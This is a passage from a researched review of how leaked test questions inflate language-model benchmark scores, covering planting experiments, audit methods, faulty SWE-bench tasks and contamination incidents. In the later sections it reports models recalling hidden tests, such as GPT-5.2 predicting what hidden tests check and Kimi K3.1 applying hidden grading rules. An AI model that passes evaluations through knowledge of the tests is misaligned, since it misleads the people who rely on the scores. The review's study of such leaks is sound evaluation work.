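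Without exposure to the test questions, the models were guessing among four options, so the whole gain came from recall. The gain implies that they recalled only 4% to 14% of the answers after 32 repetitions, far less than in Bordt and colleagues' experiment. But its size partly reflects Singh's choices to scale the adapters down to between 0.28 and 0.44 and to sample at temperatures of 0.7 or 1.8. He also tried only one number of repetitions.

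The gain remained after the tasks were reworded, but they kept the same code names, so a model could still recall the answer in the same way. Schaeffer and colleagues' models, by contrast, had to reproduce a long text after its familiar opening had changed. Together with Yang's result, this suggests that rewording is a good check for a memorised long solution but a weak one for a short fact, such as "the answer to the question about the bridge is 12".

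### How later training erases a leak

Leaked test questions also matter less if the model is then trained on enough other text. Bordt and colleagues planted questions early in the training of a 124-million-parameter model, then continued with clean text. After one further Chinchilla quantity of text (the compute-optimal amount for a model of that size), the model still had an advantage on all the planted questions. After five, it had no advantage even on questions planted 144 times. When they instead trained the model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the advantage shrank but did not disappear, so fresh text seems to be necessary.

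The researchers repeated the test on OLMo-7B, a model of nearly 7 billion weights whose training data and intermediate versions are public. Adding four copies of each question to the training data raised its accuracy by an average of 17 points. The model then lost 87% of that gain over the first 13% of its remaining training. A version about one-sixth the size lost its gain at the same rate once they adjusted the amount of text for the number of weights.

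Weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, explains part of this forgetting. If the learning rate is γ and the decay setting is λ, each step multiplies what remains of earlier updates by 1 − γλ. With γ at 0.00005 and λ at 0.1, less than 1% of an old update remains after a million steps. In the experiments, models forgot faster than this calculation predicts. Bordt and colleagues used the calculation to estimate that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Meta's Llama 3 405B the first 10%. They had to assume the decay setting for Llama, and the estimate is of little use for questions seen near the end of training.

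The effect of a real leak therefore depends on when the questions appear in training. Questions spread evenly through training had a stronger effect than those clustered at the beginning or the end. A popular benchmark that people copy onto many websites is likely to be spread evenly too. Fine-tuning follows pre-training, so answers learned then, as in Singh's experiment, come after most of the clean text that would make the model forget them.

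Schaeffer and colleagues found that training on more fresh text weakened the effect of leaked test questions in their models too. They also fine-tuned the models on MATH's separate set of practice problems. This lowered the loss on the test set for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of it but raised the loss for models that had seen more, apparently because fine-tuning overwrote the memorised solutions. If a model's test score falls after fine-tuning, its earlier score may therefore have come from memory.

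*The Contamination Paradox* offers a simple explanation for why leaked test questions can have a large effect in some cases and a negligible one in others. How much of a test a model memorises depends on its capacity, meaning the number of weights, and on its incentive, meaning how much memorising the test would reduce its training loss relative to everything else it has to learn. Commercial models have far more capacity than most of those in the experiments. Llama 3 405B, for example, has about 250 times as many weights as the largest model that Bordt and colleagues trained from scratch. But commercial models are also trained on far more text, which weakens the incentive. Because these differences have opposite effects on memorisation, it is unclear whether the small models overstate or understate the effect of leaks on commercial ones.

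Even an outsider who knew exactly how 32 copies of a test question affect a model would usually not know whether a commercial model had trained on none or a thousand. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *Position: Language model developers should report train-test overlap* that most models have no public figures on how much test data they trained on. Developers could count the copies in their own data and run planting experiments on smaller versions of their own models.

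### Practising for the type of question

A model trained on half of a test's questions learns those questions and also gets practice at that kind of test. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (Sun, Zhan and Gales, 2026) separates the two effects by comparing models trained on opposite halves of a test. Both had the same practice, so any difference between their results on a given half came from one of them having seen those questions.

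Practising the kind of task a test uses can raise a model's score a great deal, even if no test questions have leaked. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task" and don't regard it as cheating. For example, a developer might add question-and-answer examples to the pre-training text, or choose the mixture of text that does best on popular benchmarks. They compare it to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage and the organisers let everyone train that way.

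Researchers tested 56 base models, which have been through pre-training but not fine-tuning, on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Models trained after November 2023 outscored older ones trained with the same amount of computing by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to half a point, which was not statistically significant. The older models gained much more from the fine-tuning, presumably because the newer ones had already been trained on similar material.

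Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, the researchers gave the extra practice to only some of the older models. This created gaps of 9 and 22 points, which disappeared when all the models received further practice. The second experiment changed the format of the questions. On ARC and HellaSwag, two other benchmarks, newer models had no advantage when the test measured the probability a model assigned to each answer as a continuation of the question. When the same questions appeared with lettered options, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. On MMLU, removing the lettered options cut their lead from 7 points to less than 1. If the newer models had memorised the answers, they should have kept at least some advantage in both formats, so they seem to have been better at multiple-choice tests without knowing more.

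Practice also changed which models seemed able to do the task at all. Before it, models from the older Pythia family scored no better than chance on MMLU, while Qwen 1.5 models did well. After equal practice, the two families followed much the same trend. Among older models, MMLU scores first rose above chance at about the size of Pythia's model with 6.9 billion weights. After practice on 64,000 examples, that threshold fell to about the size of Pythia's model with 410 million weights. Researchers sometimes call an ability "emergent" when it appears suddenly as models grow, but here much of the suddenness came from small models' unfamiliarity with the test.

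Newer models may still be better than older ones, because the comparison holds the amount of computing constant and developers have been using more of it. The results also don't prove that the older models already had the skill, since fine-tuning on 600,000 mathematics problems may teach mathematics as well as the format of a test. Testing a model after that much fine-tuning measures what it can easily be trained to do, which may be more than it could do before.

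### Giving every model the same preparation

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, reduced how much the training teaches a model. They first trained the model by trial and error on one question with a known answer, so that it learned the format. The model then answered each test question repeatedly, and the software rewarded its most frequent answer without checking whether that answer was right. The model can therefore learn very little that it couldn't already produce, though the method can fail if the model has almost no grasp of the task to begin with.

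In the published results, versions of the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B that researchers had fine-tuned to reason better led it by an average of 27 points. After the base model and the fine-tuned versions received the same preparation, the average lead almost disappeared, which suggests that much of the fine-tuning had brought out an ability the base model already had. One version, trained on the outputs of the much stronger model DeepSeek-R1, kept its lead. On a benchmark of hospital cases, preparation raised a model's accuracy from poor to comparable with that of doctors, so a test without preparation would have badly underestimated the model.

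Wang and Heckel checked whether practising on test questions creates the kind of leak their method is meant to correct for. They prepared models on half of a mathematics test, and the models scored almost as well on the other half. The older remedy was less stable. When they fine-tuned one model on 1,000 examples from different reasoning collections, its accuracy on the same test varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. With their own method, accuracy varied by less than 1 point when they changed the starting question.

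If uneven practice distorts comparisons, equal practice should make different benchmarks rank models more similarly. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) tested this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks, fine-tuning every model on each benchmark's own practice data. Average agreement between rankings, measured by Kendall's tau, rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks put a typical pair of models in the same order about 88% of the time, up from 76%. Wang and Heckel also found closer agreement between two mathematics benchmarks with their method.

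Benchmarks may agree on a ranking that isn't the one a buyer needs. Zhang and colleagues found that after preparation, a single number per model accounted for nearly all the variation in scores. The procedure may therefore also remove real differences in what the models were good at beforehand. They recommend it as a standard part of benchmarking but accept that direct testing is still useful for judging a model that is ready to deploy. For example, a hospital that won't fine-tune its diagnostic system should test it as it is.

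Moritz Hardt, of the Max Planck Institute in Tübingen, co-wrote both studies of equal preparation. His book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the critics' case that competition encourages developers to game tests and that scores often fail to carry over to the real world. Statisticians recommended locking test questions away, but machine learning researchers put them on the internet, and benchmarks still guided the field to its successes. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) summarises his view that benchmarks are "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". To fix this, his studies propose using benchmarks to rank models after equal preparation, which doesn't require knowing what each model trained on. However, testers must be able to fine-tune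 every model they compare, which they can't do with a commercial model if they can only send it prompts.

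## Audits that look for memorised answers in released models

In the planting experiments, researchers knew how many copies of the leaked material were in the training data, so they could measure how a leak changes a score. Auditors of a released model first have to find out whether the training data contained any copies, and they usually can't read that data. They have four main methods, only one of which relies on the model's outputs alone.

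| Method | What the auditor needs | Sign of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Word matching | The training data | A run of words from the test also occurs in a training document |
| Question order | The probability the model assigns to text the auditor supplies | The model finds the published order of the questions likelier than shuffled orders |
| Word probabilities | The same | The model finds the wording of a test question unusually predictable |
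| Finishing a question | Outputs only | The model sees the first part of a question and writes out the rest |

### Searching the training data for copies

Developers mainly use word matching to clean their data before training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a model with public training data, describes a two-step search. The software first samples short runs of words from each document at regular intervals and checks whether any also occur in a benchmark. If one does, the software counts how many neighbouring runs on either side also match, because a single shared run may be a stock phrase but a long stretch is probably a copied question. It removes the document if the count is high enough.

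Such searches find a lot of test material. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on another open family of models, lists 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents. About 172,000 of the matches were near-exact copies, which is to be expected because the search looks for copies. It misses paraphrased and translated questions, as Yang and colleagues' experiment would predict. The developers removed matches only for the 18 benchmarks on which they report results.

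### The order of the questions

An auditor without the training data can still test for memorisation, because most benchmarks are files of questions in an arbitrary order. A model that wasn't trained on the file should assign the published order no higher a probability than any other, but a model that was may have learned which question follows which. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) builds a statistical test on this difference. The test needs the probabilities that the model assigns to text, which an ordinary chat window doesn't show.

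In the simplest version, the auditor computes the model's probability for the whole file in its published order, and then for 99 random shuffles. If the model never saw the file, the published order is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 1% chance of coming first. The stronger version divides the file into 50 segments and shuffles the questions within each one. For each segment i, the auditor calculates

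s_i = log p(published order) − average of log p(shuffled orders)

and then uses a t-test, a standard check on whether an average differs from zero, on the 50 results. This gives strong evidence with far less computing. For one planted test set, the chance of so large a difference without exposure was about 1 in 50 billion, and the simple version would need many billions of shuffles to show that.

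Unlike the other methods, this one guarantees a known rate of false alarms. An auditor who accuses a model only when the p-value is below 5% will wrongly accuse about 5% of clean models, provided the order of the file is arbitrary.

Oren and colleagues tried the method on a model of 1.4 billion weights after planting ten test sets in its training data. They detected all seven sets planted 10 or more times and none of the three planted once. In further runs, the detection threshold was around four copies. In Bordt and colleagues' experiments, four copies were enough to raise a similar-sized model's accuracy by 16 points, so a leak that this test can barely detect can still distort a score.

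The test also works only if the questions stay together in their original order. Bordt and colleagues scattered single questions through the training data, so their models had no order to learn. The order test would probably have found nothing, even with 144 copies of each question, when accuracy reached 95%. It would also miss cases where a website quotes only a few questions or a developer shuffles the examples before training.

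Oren and colleagues audited four released models on eight benchmarks and got one striking result, a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral 7B on the science test ARC-Easy. They treat it as borderline, because about 30 comparisons would produce at least one p-value that low by chance about 3% of the time. They also found weak signs that Mistral 7B and Llama 2 had seen MMLU. But MMLU has 57 separate files, and some of these seemed to have a meaningful order, because the test also flagged them for models that couldn't have seen them. They left out 14 files for this reason and accepted that the remaining evidence no longer amounted to proof. They recommend that anyone publishing a benchmark shuffle it first, which would take almost no effort and would make the test's guarantee valid.

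### Signals in word probabilities

Auditors have tried to check whether a model trained on a particular question using a method called membership inference. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has trained on, so the auditor measures the probability it assigns to the question's wording and flags the question if that exceeds a threshold. But a model also assigns a high probability to plain, formulaic wording that it hasn't trained on.

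*How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) summarises research showing that detectors meant to tell whether a model saw a text in training perform close to chance on large language models when the seen and unseen texts are of the same kind. Early tests often compared older text from the training data with newer text from outside it, so a detector could do well by picking up on topics and dates. Debeshee Das and colleagues found that classifiers that never consulted the model did better than the published detectors. The poor results also fit the experiments on forgetting, since a passage that a model reads once among trillions of tokens may leave very little trace.

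Detectors can also miss stronger leaks. Han Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on test questions and then gave them a short period of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that developers use to improve reasoning. This hid the signals the detectors relied on. When the researchers instead leaked the questions, with worked chains of reasoning, to models that could already reason, the detectors again did little better than guessing. Most leading models now go through reasoning training, so a clean result from one of these detectors is weak evidence that they were not trained on the test questions.

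### Finishing a question from its first part

The remaining method, which needs only the model's outputs, is to give the model the first part of a question as plain text, let it continue, and compare the continuation with the real ending. A model that reproduces 30 words of a question exactly has presumably read them before, but the match isn't proof. Ken Liu and colleagues showed in 2025 that models can complete passages word for word without having trained on them. Some endings are also easy to guess because they are stock phrases. For example, the training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, contains the ending "Express your answer as a common fraction" more than 6,500 times.

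Anand measured how often this method goes wrong. He tested seven open models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, cutting each problem off after 40%, 60% or 80% of its words. He scored the models' continuations by exact match and by a looser measure, ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. For comparison, he used 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. The 2026 contest took place after developers had finished all seven models, so any match on its problems is a false alarm.

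The models produced no exact matches on the AIME problems when they saw 40% or 60% of a problem, but matched 8.6% of the time when they saw 80%. AIME problems typically end with a request such as "Find m+n", and at 80% that was often all the model had left to write. The looser measure gave false alarms on 2.1% of attempts even at 60%.

The number of remaining words also had a large effect on MATH-500. With the 60% cut, the looser measure flagged the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31.5% of problems with eight or fewer words left, but on only 5.5% of those with at least 25 left. It flagged models outside the Qwen2.5 family on none of the problems with at least 25 words left. Anand had expected stock phrases to account for at least 30% of the flags, but the figure was 21%. More often, the first part of the problem determined the rest, as when the last words repeated a quantity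 that the problem had already defined.

To correct for easy endings, he counts a flag against a model only if models from other families typically fail to complete the same problem. At the 60% cut, this lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate from 22.6% to 11.4% and brought every model outside its family below 2%. But if several families trained on the same leaked question, their models would all complete it, and the auditor would wrongly attribute their success to an easy ending.

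The method can also miss a model's past exposure to test problems. DeepSeek made one of the seven models by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the outputs of its R1 model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B can recite more than half of MATH-500, but the fine-tuned version completed only 2.6% of the problems exactly. It may have forgotten them, or it may have lost the ability to recite the questions while still benefiting from having seen them.

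Olmo 3 raises similar doubts. Its full training data isn't indexed for searching, so Anand searched OLMo 2's instead and found 15-word runs from 183 of the 346 MATH-500 problems long enough to check. But the problems Olmo 3 could finish were generally not the ones that turned up in the searches. It finished 1 of the 28 problems found in a large collection of web text and 16 of the 163 found in neither collection. The comparison is rough, because Olmo 3's developers had removed benchmark questions from the later training stages. Still, Anand's advice to treat a negative result as weak evidence seems right.

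### Qwen2.5 and the random rewards

The best-known use of this method concerns Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. In 2025 several research groups reported that these models became much better at competition mathematics after reinforcement learning with very little guidance. Rulin Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math's score on MATH-500 rose even when the model was rewarded at random instead of for right answers. Random rewards can't teach a model which answers are right, so the improvement had to come from something already in the model. Llama models seldom improved this way.

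Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen2.5's training data included test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. It did so for almost none of the problems that appeared after its training ended. They then wrote a program, RandomCalculation, that generates new arithmetic problems of any length, and repeated the reinforcement learning on these. Accurate rewards improved the model's results, but random and incorrect rewards gave no consistent gain.

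The evidence that Qwen2.5 had seen the questions is strong. Anand found no false alarms with the same scoring and 60% cut, and found signs of recall specific to Qwen2.5 in two other models from the family. Reciting a question doesn't prove that the model also saw its answer, but published copies of competition problems often include solutions.

It is less certain that memory explains the gains from random rewards. The RandomCalculation problems are new, but they also differ in content from those in MATH-500, because they are long calculations rather than problems that a solver has to interpret. Shao and colleagues suggested instead that the training made the model rely more often on useful habits from pre-training, such as reasoning in computer code. Both explanations could be partly true. Comparing old and new competition problems of the same style and difficulty would distinguish between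 them better.

Either way, researchers had drawn conclusions about training methods from a model that could recite much of the test. Wang and Heckel found that equal preparation brings out abilities already present in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but if their tests included leaked problems, some of what the preparation brought out may have been memorised answers.

### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

An audit may reveal faulty questions, a separate problem from leaked answers. Both problems affected SWE-bench Verified, which was for a time the standard test of programming ability. Each of its 500 tasks gives a model a real problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model writes a fix without seeing the tests that will grade it, and it succeeds only if all of them pass. OpenAI selected the tasks in 2024 with the help of software engineers who removed bad ones.

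OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, reports a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or 82 of them:

- In 49 tasks, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the fix. One task from the code-checking tool Pylint could be solved in many ways, but its tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem report never mentions.
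- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for things nobody had asked for. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one fault, while its tests cover three.
- The other 7 tasks had various other faults.

OpenAI chose to review tasks that a strong model found hard, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the full 500, and the unreviewed tasks may include more. If a model could pass those 82 only by luck or prior knowledge, its highest possible score without either would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so models had nearly reached the limit of what the test could measure.

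### The `edit_only` task and the 15-turn probe

Such faults make a capable model look worse. They can also expose a leak, because a model that passes an almost impossible task must have got the missing information from somewhere. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the problem report doesn't explicitly specify. A good programmer could add the feature under another name and fail. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added an `edit_only` parameter in about version 4.1 or 4.2 and predicted that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

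In a hypothetical test of 200 equally skilled models on this task, 100 have read about the change and 100 haven't. If half of the first group recall the name and 1% of the second group guess it, 50 models from the first group will pass and 1 from the second. A pass would then be about 98% likely to come from a model with prior knowledge. It would be almost no evidence of programming skill, and a model that remembered Django's history well could outscore one that was better at programming.

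GPT-5.2 seems to have drawn on Django's public release notes, which an experienced Django developer might also know, so it didn't need to have seen the benchmark itself. But the release notes contained the part of the answer that the task left out. On a task without this omission, nobody could have told from the finished code whether GPT-5.2 had remembered the fix or worked it out.

OpenAI then searched for leaks more widely, using one model to prompt others. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, tests and reference fix, and had it try over 15 turns to draw memorised details from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much new detail each reply contained, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself. OpenAI's staff reviewed the strongest examples, and the company published one for each model.

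The examples differ in how strongly they suggest memorisation. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description, along with the corrected line of code and its line number. GPT-5.2 received a hint that Django shouldn't query its database when a username is missing, and it wrote out the exact fix, including a check for a missing password that the hint hadn't mentioned. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy, but the reference fix deletes those lines. The model was therefore quoting the old version, which it could have learned from Astropy's public code without seeing the fix.

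OpenAI concluded that all the models it tested had seen at least some of the problems and solutions. Its examples support this for Gemini and GPT-5.2 but are weaker for Claude. OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks each model could recall, or the results of a similar probe on new tasks, so readers can't tell from the audit how much of any score came from memory. The company decided to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, where the same probe had found fewer and milder leaks and no model had reproduced a complete fix.

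### SWE-Bench Pro and the retracted recommendation

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, dates the audit to July 2026. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents that could run the code then investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision on each, which left 200 tasks classed as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each suspicious task and judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI put the share of broken tasks at about 30% and retracted its recommendation of the benchmark, five months after making it.

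This audit examined faulty tasks rather than leaks. Some faults were the same as before, such as tests that required unstated details, and some prompts pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour. Other faults helped the models by letting an incomplete fix pass. The engineers named tests that checked too little as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

These figures allow a rough check on the top score. Excluding the lenient tasks, about 25% of the benchmark is broken in ways that would tend to fail a good solution by the engineers' count, and about 23% by the agents' count. If a model could pass none of these tasks by skill, it could score at most 75% to 77% by skill alone, yet the best model reached 80.3%. Either the reviewers were too strict, or models sometimes guessed or remembered the hidden requirements. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI mentioned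 "evidence of memorization" on SWE-Bench Pro when it announced the launch of GPT-5.5 in April, and that Anthropic reported similar signs for some problems when it launched Claude Opus 4.7.

Faulty tasks can't explain the 57-point rise, because the tasks were the same for every model. The models' skill, scaffolds or exposure to the tasks must have changed. Outsiders can't easily separate these causes because, as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI published its findings but not its verdict on each task. With those verdicts, anyone could rescore the models on the sound tasks alone and check whether newer models had gained most on tasks that require unstated details.

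### What developers find in their own data

Developers can search their training data directly for more than exact copies of benchmark questions. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a filter for the company's post-training data. The filter reduces each training sample to its problem statement, then shortlists similar benchmark questions using both shared runs of words and a numerical measure of similar meaning. A language model classifies each pair, separating copies, paraphrases and leaked answers from questions that merely share a style. The filter then removes samples with severe matches.

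NVIDIA tested the judge on more than 10,000 altered questions from two benchmarks, including paraphrases and translations, mixed with a similar number of harmless samples. The judge flagged 87.5% of the altered questions from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 79.1% of those from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with one false alarm. In the real data, the filter removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the total. These samples matched 1,808 questions, 6% of all the questions in the 30 benchmarks NVIDIA checked.

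That comes to about 11 samples for each matched question. In Bordt and colleagues' experiments, 12 copies let the largest model recall most of the planted answers, although those were exact copies planted during pre-training. If the judge misses real leaks as often as it missed the altered questions, between 3,000 and 5,500 related samples may have stayed in the data. An outsider testing the finished model could hardly have made these estimates. NVIDIA could because it had both the data and a measured error rate for its search.

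Test questions can easily leak into training data without the developer noticing. In July 2026, a German research consortium released Soofi S, an open model for German and English, and published much of its training data. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reported at the launch that the model beat NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture, by 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond. People who examined the published data then found rephrased GPQA questions in both English and German translation.

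Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) explain the error in a corrected version of their report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*. They had meant to include rephrased practice questions from 25 benchmarks and had selected them by looking for files labelled "train". GPQA has no practice questions, but the site that hosts it labels its only file, the test itself, "train" by default. Three other benchmarks had entered the data in similar ways, though the consortium hadn't reported scores on them.

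The developers had tracked the model's scores throughout the last main stage of training and noticed nothing unusual. Its GPQA Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4. Over the same period it gained 18.3 points on a programming test and 9 points on the science and mathematics part of MMLU, so an 11-point gain on GPQA looked ordinary. Some of the GPQA gain may have been real improvement, but nobody has measured how much. Droste and colleagues write that such slow inflation cannot be distinguished from real progress by looking at the scores alone.

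The methods available to outsiders would probably have missed this leak as well. The question-order test detects a memorised file and the completion test detects memorised wording, but Soofi S had trained on rewritten questions. The consortium removed GPQA from its results and now checks every dataset against a list based on the benchmarks' original publications. It also searches for matching runs of words, but that search alone might not have caught the rephrased questions. Members of the consortium told The Decoder that the incident shows the value of openness, which is a fair point because outsiders found the leak by reading the data.

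The leak that affected Grok 4.5's results on CursorBench became known only because a developer disclosed it. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trained Grok 4.5 with SpaceXAI and usually reports its models' scores on CursorBench, its own programming benchmark. In a footnote to the launch announcement, *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor says that an old copy of its codebase accidentally entered the training data and gave the model an advantage on the benchmark. Cursor left out the score and removed the code from the data for future models. Outsiders can't run CursorBench or search that codebase, so they had no practical way to discover the leak. Even Cursor, which could do both, describes the exact effect on the score as unclear.

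## Tests made of new or unsolved questions

A tester who can't search a model's training data can instead write questions that didn't exist when the developer collected that data, so the model can't have memorised the answers. In the earlier example, an 80% chance of recall made a correct answer almost worthless as evidence, and a new question removes that chance. This is the best practical argument that a model's outputs can be enough to show what it can do.

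New questions range from old ones with different numbers to problems that nobody has solved. A model may still have an advantage on a new question if it was trained on a similar one.

### Rewritten twins of an old test

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, created GSM1k, a new version of the school mathematics test GSM8K. People wrote its 1,205 problems without using language models, and the researchers matched them to the originals by number of solution steps and size of answer. They then checked that the new test was no harder. People solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones. When shown four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 22% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. Two models trained on text from before 2021, when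 GSM8K came out, did about equally well on both tests.

Some later models did up to 8 percentage points worse on the new problems, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every model size. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Even Phi-2, which scored 6 points lower, solved more than half of the new problems, so it had learned to do some of the arithmetic.

Memorised answers are only one possible cause of such a gap. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that the twin may be harder in some way nobody matched, or that a model may have adapted to GSM8K's style, and that scores alone can't separate these causes. In Zhang and colleagues' results, models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger gaps, but one of the largest gaps belonged to a Mistral variant that assigned it a fairly low probability. A school that wants to know how well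 a model solves new problems can use the score on the new test without knowing what inflated the old one.

By June 2024 the best models scored over 95% on GSM8K, so the test no longer distinguishes between them, but researchers still use it to compare base models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four recent base models by letting each keep writing after it had answered a question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other test questions with their answers, and over many runs it reproduced 80% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced less than 1%.

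The researchers then counted every recited question as wrong, and ERNIE's score fell from 91% to 17%. The lower figure is a minimum, because a model may be able to solve a question it has also memorised. The two scores imply that ERNIE answered about 92% of the questions it could recite correctly, and 86% of the rest. It may have trained on the rest too without being able to recite them, so only a new twin would show how much arithmetic the model can do.

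### Changing the names and numbers

Writing twins by hand is slow, so Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) automated it in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and filled each one with new names and numbers 50 times, producing 50 versions of the 100-question test. Of 25 models, 21 did better on the original questions than on a typical new version. Changing only the names made little difference, while changing the numbers lowered scores more.

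Mirzadeh and colleagues also added remarks that sounded relevant but weren't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. One small model's score fell by over 65% on problems of this kind. The researchers suggested that language models copy reasoning steps from their training data and can't reason logically.

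Part of their evidence was that scores varied between versions of the test, by more than 12 points for one model. But ordinary unreliability can cause this much variation. If a model had an independent 80% chance of getting each question right, its best and worst scores on 50 tests of 100 questions each would typically be about 18 points apart.

In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the changed-numbers test on 20 of the models. After accounting for the fact that 50 versions of one question are not 50 independent questions, they found a statistically significant change in only 8 models. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and adjusting for this removed the effect in 4 of the 8. Microsoft's phi-2 stopped doing worse on the new versions once it could write a short program to do the calculation, which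 suggests that it was bad at arithmetic, not at working out the steps. The researchers found a better explanation than learned patterns for all but two models.

The reanalysis doesn't prove that the other 12 models were unaffected, since a test built on 100 original questions can easily miss a drop of a few points. It also leaves out the irrelevant remarks, which had the largest effect.

Later models have mostly overcome these problems on school mathematics. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) expanded the same 100 questions into 4,473 tests and ran them on four models from 2024 and 2025. The stronger models handled rewording, typing errors and changed layouts well, and Gemini 2.5 Flash also handled irrelevant sentences. All four did badly when the prompt included contradictory instructions, such as an order to disregard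 part of the problem, but that result shows more about which instructions a model follows than about whether it can do the mathematics.

Some current models still score lower on programming tasks when the tasks are changed. A benchmark called MaxxBench, by Lo and Lo, alters the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from an older test, for example by asking for lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports tests on both sets, in which DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The altered tasks may simply be harder. A check with human programmers, like the human check for GSM1k, could show whether they are.

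There is more direct evidence that Kimi has seen test material. Schaeffer and Räuker found that in 23% of its attempts at another programming benchmark, Kimi K3.1 stated grading rules that appear only in the hidden tests, while its predecessor never did. One task is to write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and the model listed the vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. This example is weak by itself, because a musician might assume the usual ranges. But when Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict one of the hidden rules, the model kept applying the old rule, which it can't have inferred from the edited task.

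### Questions dated after training ended

Testers can also collect questions that appear naturally and record their dates, as LiveCodeBench does with problems from programming contests. They can then compare a model's score on contests held before its cutoff, the date when its training data ends, with its score on later ones. Some DeepSeek models and GPT-4o did worse on problems that the website LeetCode published after their cutoffs.

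A fall like that doesn't prove memorisation, because contests have also become harder. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) corrects for this with comparison models whose cutoffs come after every problem in the test. All the problems could have been in these models' training data, so a fall in their scores should come from difficulty. If a model's score falls by 15 points after its cutoff and the comparison models' scores fall by 10 at the same date, only the remaining 5 points could be due to memorisation.

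In a real case, DeepSeek-V3-0324, a model with a cutoff of July 2024, still showed a difference of about that size after the correction: 5 points, with a margin of error that included zero. The researchers didn't count it as a leak because the difference was larger when they split the problems at April or May 2024 than at the model's actual cutoff.

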